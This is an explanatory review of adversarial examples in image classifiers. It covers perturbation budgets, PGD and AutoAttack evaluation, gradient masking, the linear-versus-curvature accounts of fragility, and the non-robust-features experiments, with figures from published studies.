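# Why Learned Features Are Open to Adversarial Attack, and What Robustness Costs in Accuracy

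## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. In a common illustration, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but gives it a different label after an attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels. The two pictures look identical to a person. Researchers can now train networks that resist such changes much better, but these robust networks usually classify ordinary photographs less accurately. Researchers disagree about why networks learn features that such small changes can disrupt, and about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

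Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and a few standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

### From pixels to scores

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total, usually rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. The result is the unit's activation.

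A feature is any quantity that the network computes from its input and uses to decide. It may be the activation of one unit or a weighted combination of many activations, which amounts to a direction in the layer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that the pictures that most strongly activated a randomly chosen direction had as much visibly in common, such as a stroke in the same part of a digit, as those that most strongly activated a single unit. This is a reason to count directions as features, as well as units. The last layer combines the features into one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores.

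In a linear classifier the score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, g(x) = w·x + b. Raising pixel j by a small amount changes the score by wⱼ times that amount, whatever the picture shows. The gradient of the score, meaning the list of rates at which it responds to each input value, is therefore the same list w everywhere. With one layer of hidden units in between, the score becomes

g(x) = Σₖ wₖ σ(vₖ·x + bₖ) + b,

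where σ is the activation function and vₖ holds the weights of hidden unit k. The gradient is now Σₖ wₖ σ′(vₖ·x + bₖ) vₖ, and because the slope σ′ depends on x, so does the gradient. This is what non-linear means here. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums by zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a network built from it is linear in patches: as long as the same units stay active, the score responds to the pixels exactly as a linear one would.

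### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving it readable (recounted in *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli, 2017). Two groups extended the idea to non-linear models in 2013.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient of the classifier's score to find the most damaging change within a fixed distance of the original input. On MNIST, their attack made a linear classifier label a "3" as a "7", though the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF file was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

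Szegedy and colleagues coined the name "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change r to an input x that makes the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class, and found one for every sample they tried. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, labelled a set of imperceptibly altered photographs "ostrich". On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly legible, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes are therefore rare among all possible changes of their size, and testing with random noise will miss them. Examples made for one MNIST model also caused errors in the others, at rates from 2% to 87%.

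### Budgets and norms

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with another picture, so a claim of robustness needs a stated limit. This limit, the perturbation budget ε, is the maximum size of the change as measured by a chosen norm. For a change δ, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, max |δⱼ|, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σ δⱼ²).

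*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the budgets that had become standard in the literature: ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers pick such values so that the true label should stay the same. Work on guaranteed robustness commonly uses smaller ℓ2 budgets, from 36/255 to 108/255. The table converts each budget into both measures, assuming ImageNet images are the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

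| Budget | Greatest possible ℓ2 length | Greatest change to one value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 1.74 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 0.50 | 127 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | 0.42 | 108 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 0.14 | 36 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 6.09 | 4 |

The first entry comes from changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about four times 108/255. Yet an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker shift a single colour value by 127 steps, sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. Each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids, so scores under the two are not directly comparable.

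Real attackers do not have to keep their changes within a norm budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. They also assume that the attacker knows the model and its defence completely, since security that depends on a secret algorithm tends not to last.

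### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy would ideally be the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Evaluators instead find upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

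A successful attack on an image proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack proves little, because a better one might have succeeded. Papers report robust accuracy as the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, so the reported figure is an upper estimate of the model's true robust accuracy.

From below, they certify. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer for a given image. One way to get it, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, combines the margin with the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with such a proof. It is a lower estimate, since a proof may be out of reach for an image on which the model is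 in fact robust. For one model, test set and budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack overturns 35 of those answers, and certificates cover another 40. The true robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 55%. This interval can be wide, especially for models that weren't trained with certification in mind.

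### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. (It is called descent because raising the loss lowers its negative.) Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

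1. Start from a random image whose values all lie within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, at the current image.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project back into the budget: reset any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
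5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the predicted class is wrong.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(xₜ, y)), where L is the loss, y the true label and Π the projection. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step of size ε.

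Measured robustness depends considerably on how much effort goes into the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network by adversarial training, using inputs attacked afresh at each training step. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

They also restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This has held up well for their own networks but not for networks in general.

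### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network gives the true class a probability very near 1, the gradient of this loss almost vanishes, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions. In one published CIFAR-10 model, they found that almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the model's scores by a constant let the same PGD attack succeed far more often.

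Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, needs no tuning and runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. The first two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. When Croce and Hein tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

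RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes models that have zero gradients, produce outputs that involve randomness, or run an optimisation loop for each input, because standard attacks give unreliable results on them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 models across RobustBench's CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet rankings. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, up from 45.8% in 2017.

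Even these figures are upper estimates. One model on the leaderboard had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then reduced it to 7.4% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times. Thorough testing is also slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on a high-end graphics processor to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images for one large model.

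### Gradient masking

Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it has misled researchers from the start. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, the neural networks' scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack had almost no gradient to follow and stopped after a few steps. This at first made the networks seem much more robust than the other classifiers. Once the attack also made files more like typical harmless ones, it succeeded far more often.

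Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on masking, and the three researchers broke six of them completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defenders had set themselves. The masking took several forms, and each had a countermeasure:

- Some defences used operations with no usable derivative. The attackers ran these operations normally but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
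- Others altered the input at random. Averaging the gradient over many random draws recovered a reliable direction.
- Others ran long chains of computation in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without bound. Rewriting the problem in different variables avoided the chain.

An evaluation shows signs of gradient masking if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, if a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. Other signs are that a larger perturbation budget doesn't produce more successful attacks, or that an unlimited budget doesn't reduce accuracy to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, reports a clear case of the last sign, in which one network kept 16% accuracy under an attack that could change every pixel completely.

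Passing a standard attack does not rule out masking, as the defence "ensemble everything everywhere" showed. It classifies many noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. They then built adversarial examples against a copy of the model with a simpler rule for combining predictions, and used them on the original. This alone lowered robust accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness, adding more steps and using a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. The test covered only 100 images, but a fall of 50 points is far larger than sampling error.

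The first version of the same evaluation had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget, which made the defence look weaker than it was. A measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate only if the attack stays within the budget, so Zhang and colleagues now recommend that attackers save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

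## Whether linear or non-linear behaviour makes networks fragile

A common explanation for adversarial examples is that deep networks compute highly non-linear functions of an image's pixels. A non-linear score can change sharply over a short distance, so a network could classify a photograph correctly and misclassify a near copy of it. Szegedy and colleagues leaned towards this view in 2013. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling would rarely hit. To explain how a network could do well on a test set and still fail so close to every image in it, they suggested that the pockets might be scattered like the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the number line is almost certainly irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how often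 adversarial examples occur.

The paper's own measurements fit the idea poorly. Three of its MNIST models were linear classifiers with no hidden layers. For the most accurate of these, an average change of 0.062 per pixel was enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Two networks with two hidden layers needed changes of 0.058 and 0.065. A model with linear scores was about as easy to fool as a non-linear one, so fragility does not require non-linearity. A heavy penalty on large weights made a linear classifier harder to fool, raising the necessary change to 0.14, but its test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

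### How small changes add up in a linear score

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour is enough to cause the problem when the input has many dimensions. Take a linear score g(x) = w·x + b, and let an attacker add a change δ in which no entry exceeds ε. The score then moves by

w·δ = Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ.

Each term in this sum is largest when δⱼ has the full size ε and the same sign as wⱼ, which makes it ε|wⱼ|. The most damaging change is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), and it shifts the score by

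ε Σⱼ |wⱼ| = ε·m·n,

where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ budget limits each input value separately, so it does not get any tighter as the picture gets larger. The shift, however, grows in proportion to n if the weights keep their size.

Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and that ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Each value contributes 0.00031 to the shift in the score, and together they contribute 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) is ε × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017. The deliberate change therefore moves the score √3,072 ≈ 55 times as far as a typical random one. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, the ratio would be 388.

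The ratio is the same under an ℓ2 budget. The best attack then moves the input along w and shifts the score by ε times the Euclidean length of w. With ε = 0.5, the shift is 0.28, compared with about 0.005 for a random change of equal length.

The cancellation also explains why training on noisy images helps so little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε. A one-step attack still fooled it on 86.2% of test images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

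Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the answer depends on the margin. The argument also takes the weights as given, so it does not explain why training spreads weight over so many pixels. Non-robust features help explain this.

### How far the linear account carries over to deep networks

A deep network is not linear, so the argument applies to it only if its scores are close to linear within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they usually are, because linear behaviour makes networks easier to train and designers have chosen components such as ReLU accordingly. Even older sigmoid units, whose response flattens at both ends, work best when training keeps them in their nearly linear middle range.

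The fast gradient sign method began as a test of whether linear behaviour makes networks fragile. It computes the gradient at the original image and treats it as the weight vector of a linear model. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack raised a linear classifier's error to 99.9%. It also raised the error to 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. When the researchers varied the step size along the same direction, the scores followed visibly straight segments. The wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay only in small pockets.

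The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make similar mistakes. The maxout network and a linear classifier chose the same wrong class for 84.6% of the adversarial examples that were built against the maxout network and fooled both models.

The success of these attacks shows that the gradient points in a damaging direction, but not that the score is linear all the way from the original input to the perturbed one.

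### A strongly non-linear alternative

If linearity is to blame, a model that is far from linear should resist better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF unit responds to the distance between the input and a centre μ, and its output is

p(x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)),

where β is a matrix of weights that makes the exponent more negative as x moves away from μ. A linear score keeps growing for as long as the input moves along w. An RBF unit is confident only near its centre.

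Under the one-step attack at ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST test images, far fewer than the linear classifier or the maxout network. Its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered images, so its low confidence could have served as a warning. Confidence can fall this low because the network's class probabilities need not add up to one.

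RBF units resist attack but generalise poorly to new images, because they tolerate little variation in the input. The researchers did not report the RBF network's error on unaltered images. They also tried deeper networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every model that was non-linear enough to resist attack had a high error even on its own training images. They suspected that better optimisation methods might remove this conflict between easy training and robustness.

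The comparison somewhat favours the RBF network, because the attack relies on the model being nearly linear. An attack that took several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each, might have fooled the network more often.

### Broad regions with curved edges

Later measurements support the view that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets. The decision boundary is the set of images at which a classifier's two highest scores tie. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, mapped it around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that reaches the boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the later changes should be much longer than the first.

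The adversarial changes needed along later directions were only slightly longer than the first. For an ordinarily trained network, a change of ℓ2 length 0.25 reduced accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91% along the first direction and to 10.48% along the tenth. At length 0.5, accuracy was zero along each of the first ten. The boundary also stayed close along random mixtures of these directions, although the test covered only mixtures that reached it at valid pixel values, which for this network was at least 40% of them. Attackers therefore have a large, continuous region to aim at. Random noise misses it because even 50 directions are a tiny part of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

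The boundary of this region is curved. At every point that Paiton and colleagues examined, it bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and it bent more sharply along adversarial directions than along random ones. In ordinary networks, it bent away from the image on average. This is evidence against another proposal, that adversarial examples come from sharp spikes in the boundary. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it further from the image.

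### Slope and curvature

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature inside any one linear region. Its gradient can still change a great deal between regions, and a perturbation of the allowed size may cross many of them. "Curvature" here means change in the gradient over a short but finite distance.

An inequality from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, separates this effect from the linear one. For a loss ℓ and any change δ within the budget,

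|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The first term on the right is the change in loss predicted from the gradient at the original image. Under an ℓ∞ budget it is at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as in the linear account. The second term, γ, is the largest error of this linear prediction anywhere within the budget, so it is zero if the loss is linear.

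In ordinary networks, γ is substantial. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 4/255. Accuracy was 38.0% after one gradient step and 0.2% after twenty. If the loss had been linear within the budget, the extra steps would not have lowered accuracy further. After further training on adversarial examples, accuracy was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under the twenty-step attack, so the loss had become much closer to linear.

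The same researchers worked out how curvature affects the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose that the loss must rise by c before the answer changes, that the gradient has length g, and that ν is the largest curvature in any direction. If the loss is approximately quadratic and the gradient points along the direction of largest curvature, the distance is

(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

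With g = c = 1, the distance is 1 when the curvature ν is close to zero, 0.36 when ν = 10 and 0.13 when ν = 100. If the gradient doesn't point in the most curved direction, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance. In practice, the gradient leans towards that direction. The average cosine of the angle between them was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

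### Training networks to be flatter

A correlation between flatness and robustness could be a by-product of adversarial training, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to produce flatness directly with a method called CURE. CURE computes the gradient at an image and at a second point a short distance along the gradient's sign, and penalises the squared difference between the two. It never trains on the loss of an attacked image. After twenty passes through the training data, the robust accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 at 8/255 rose from zero to 36.3%, while its clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Gradient masking does not seem to explain the gain. On a larger network, a hundred-step attack reduced robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was less successful than PGD.

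Qin and colleagues penalised γ itself and the slope term from their inequality, and called this the local linearity regulariser (LLR). The table compares both methods with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The two groups of rows use different attacks, so robust accuracies are comparable only within a group.

| Network and attack | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
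| Wide-ResNet-28-10, twenty-step PGD (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Wide-ResNet-40-8, PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn (Qin and colleagues) | CURE | 84.5% | 45.5% |
| | Adversarial | 85.3% | 49.8% |
| | LLR | 86.3% | 52.8% |

On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, LLR achieved 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. It also took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware, because it needed only two attack steps per image instead of thirty. With perturbations of up to 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

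These experiments show that a flatter loss is associated with robustness even when training does not minimise the loss on attacked images. They do not show that curvature affects robustness independently of slope. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores, so even a linear classifier has a curved loss, and the curvature increases with the size of its weights. Penalising curvature will therefore tend to shrink the slope as well. Qin and colleagues proved that, under a quadratic approximation, a small γ forces the slope term to be small too, provided that the network gives the true class a reasonably high probability. Some of the benefit of CURE and LLR may therefore come from reducing the sensitivity that the linear account describes.

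### Collapse in single-step adversarial training

A failure in a faster form of adversarial training shows local non-linearity more clearly. Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every training image needs several gradient steps. The fast gradient sign method needs only one. At larger perturbation budgets, however, training with this method often goes well for a while, and then the network suddenly loses all its robustness, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

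Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced it to a loss of local linearity. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Unlike the curvature penalties, it does not depend on the gradient's length. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, and it collapsed around the 23rd pass through the data:

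| | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the one-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A one-step attack finds the worst change only if the loss is linear within the budget. Once the gradient at the image no longer predicts the gradient nearby, the single step produces harmless changes. Training then teaches the network to resist those changes, while PGD still finds the damaging ones. Single-step training works at first because networks start out nearly linear. The ResNet-18's gradient alignment was 0.85 with random initial weights.

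Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the collapse does not require depth by reproducing it in a network with a single layer of four filters, each a small pattern of weights applied across the whole image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine-grained noise. Its output on a clean image was mostly negative, so the ReLU set most of it to zero. A little random noise made the output positive at nearly half the positions, which switched those units on and changed the gradient. Removing this filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

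An earlier remedy was to start the single step from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this helps mainly because it makes the average change shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. At a budget of 8/255, single-step training that was stopped before any collapse gave a robust accuracy of 36.4%. A random start raised it to 45.6%, but reducing the step to 7/255 without a random start gave 45.4%. Networks trained with the random start still collapsed at a budget of 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than the plain single-step method.

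Qin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. Adversarial training with one or two PGD steps gave 0.0% robust accuracy, while training with four, eight or sixteen steps gave about 46%. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, roughly a hundred times larger than with four or more. When they trained with two steps but penalised γ alone, robust accuracy was 44.5%. The number of steps needed depends on the set-up, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network with two steps at the same budget. They also found no collapse on ImageNet with single-step training at 2/255 or 4/255.

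Catastrophic overfitting shows that training can make a network strongly non-linear near its data, which hides adversarial examples from a weak attack. It doesn't explain why ordinary networks are fragile, because they aren't trained against such an attack.

### Which non-linearity matters

Robust networks need some non-linearity. A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it cannot stay flat around each training image and still give different images very different scores. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a hidden layer can do both. Its score has to be flat near the training images and bend somewhere between them.

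Recent work on activation functions fits this account only loosely. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) adversarially trained networks with activation functions whose sharpest bend they could adjust. They measured the bend by the function's largest second derivative, which is 0.25 for softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and grows without limit as the function approaches ReLU's sharp corner. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest for values between 4 and 10 in two architectures, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with three training methods, though they trained only one network per setting. They explain the result by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which has more to do with how well training works than with how the network's scores change around an image.

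Some people use "non-linear" more loosely, to mean that small changes grow as they pass through the layers. Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change, and the product of their eight figures is about 790,000. Brau and colleagues warn that such products usually overstate the true growth. A stack of purely linear layers can also magnify changes in this way, so growth through layers is no evidence that non-linearity is the cause of fragility.

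Sensitivity summed over many inputs, a linear effect, probably accounts for more of the fragility than curvature near the data does. The evidence supports curvature as a contributor too, because it brings the boundary closer and makes multi-step attacks much stronger than single-step ones. In the ordinary ResNet-18 at 4/255, a single step along the gradient's sign removed about 57 percentage points of accuracy, and twenty steps removed 95. The linear share seems to be larger after adversarial training has flattened the loss. In the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, one step at 8/255 removed 31 points and twenty steps removed 42.

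## Fragile features that predict the label, and why training learns them

The linear account does not explain why training spreads a network's weight over so many inputs. The data may be part of the reason. If images contain faint patterns that predict the label, a network trained only for accuracy will use them, even though an attacker can easily reverse them. According to theoretical work, gradient training can also produce fragile features on data that would support robust ones.

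### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave exact definitions for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. They treat a feature as any function f of the input, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Its usefulness is its average agreement with the label,

E[y·f(x)].

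Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has changed every input, within the budget, to make the agreement as low as possible:

E[min y·f(x + δ)], with the minimum taken over all permitted δ.

A feature is called useful if its usefulness is positive, and robust if its robust usefulness is also positive. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data but has negative robust usefulness, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average. Training with the usual loss favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

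For linear features, robust usefulness splits neatly into two parts, as Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed. Let f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the root mean square of a·x over the data. Under an ℓ2 budget,

robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖/s.

The subtracted term is the feature's fragility. It is large when a·x varies little from image to image, because a small change is then as large as the natural differences between classes.

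Suppose an input consists of two numerical features. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With ε = 0.2, the two features compare as follows.

| | Correct when used alone | Usefulness | Fragility | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 84% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
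| Second number | 98% | 0.89 | 1.79 | −0.89 |

The second number predicts the label better than the first, and is also the one an attacker can reverse. If the two numbers vary independently and follow normal distributions, the most accurate classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical input then scores 5, and changing the input by a length of 0.2 can shift the score by 8.

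Ilyas and colleagues analysed this kind of data in general. When they trained against an ℓ2 attacker, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, the classifier learned the correct means but replaced each variance σ² by a larger one,

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances in the example become 1.19 and 0.117, and the two weights are almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.85. A typical input now scores 0.92, and the attacker can shift this by only 0.24. Robust training has made the classifier rely less on the more predictive number, and in a similar setting Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict.

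### Images rebuilt to keep only robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Working with CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50, they built a new training set in four steps.

1. Train the network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, record the activations in the layer just before the class scores. These are the features that the robust network uses to decide.
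3. Take another training image at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same activations as x.
4. Give the adjusted image the label of x.

Any other feature in the new image should come from the random starting image and so should not predict the label. The researchers then trained a fresh network on the new images with standard training and tested it on real images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

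| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the changed data produced a partly robust network. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this robustness, because robust accuracy levelled off at about 48% even when PGD ran for 2,500 steps. Networks with a different architecture from the filter's showed the same pattern, so the images do not simply encode the filter's weights.

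The new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and real images. At a budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy was 77.3% on its own training images, 62.5% on rebuilt test images and 48.3% on real test images. The filter is also imperfect, because step 3 may leave or create fragile patterns that happen to match the label.

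### Attacked images relabelled with the target class

The rebuilt images suggest that removing fragile features makes a network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment to test whether a network can classify accurately using only fragile features.

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
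3. Use 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the image to the target class, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3 on ImageNet.
4. Replace the image's true label with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the relabelled images, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

In the new training set, a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". It still looks like a dog to a person, and only the perturbation connects it with cats. The new network classified many real images correctly. If the perturbations were arbitrary quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing about real cats from them.

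| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups of classes |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the nine groups are very unequal in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so a network that recognised little besides dogs could do well if the test set kept these proportions.

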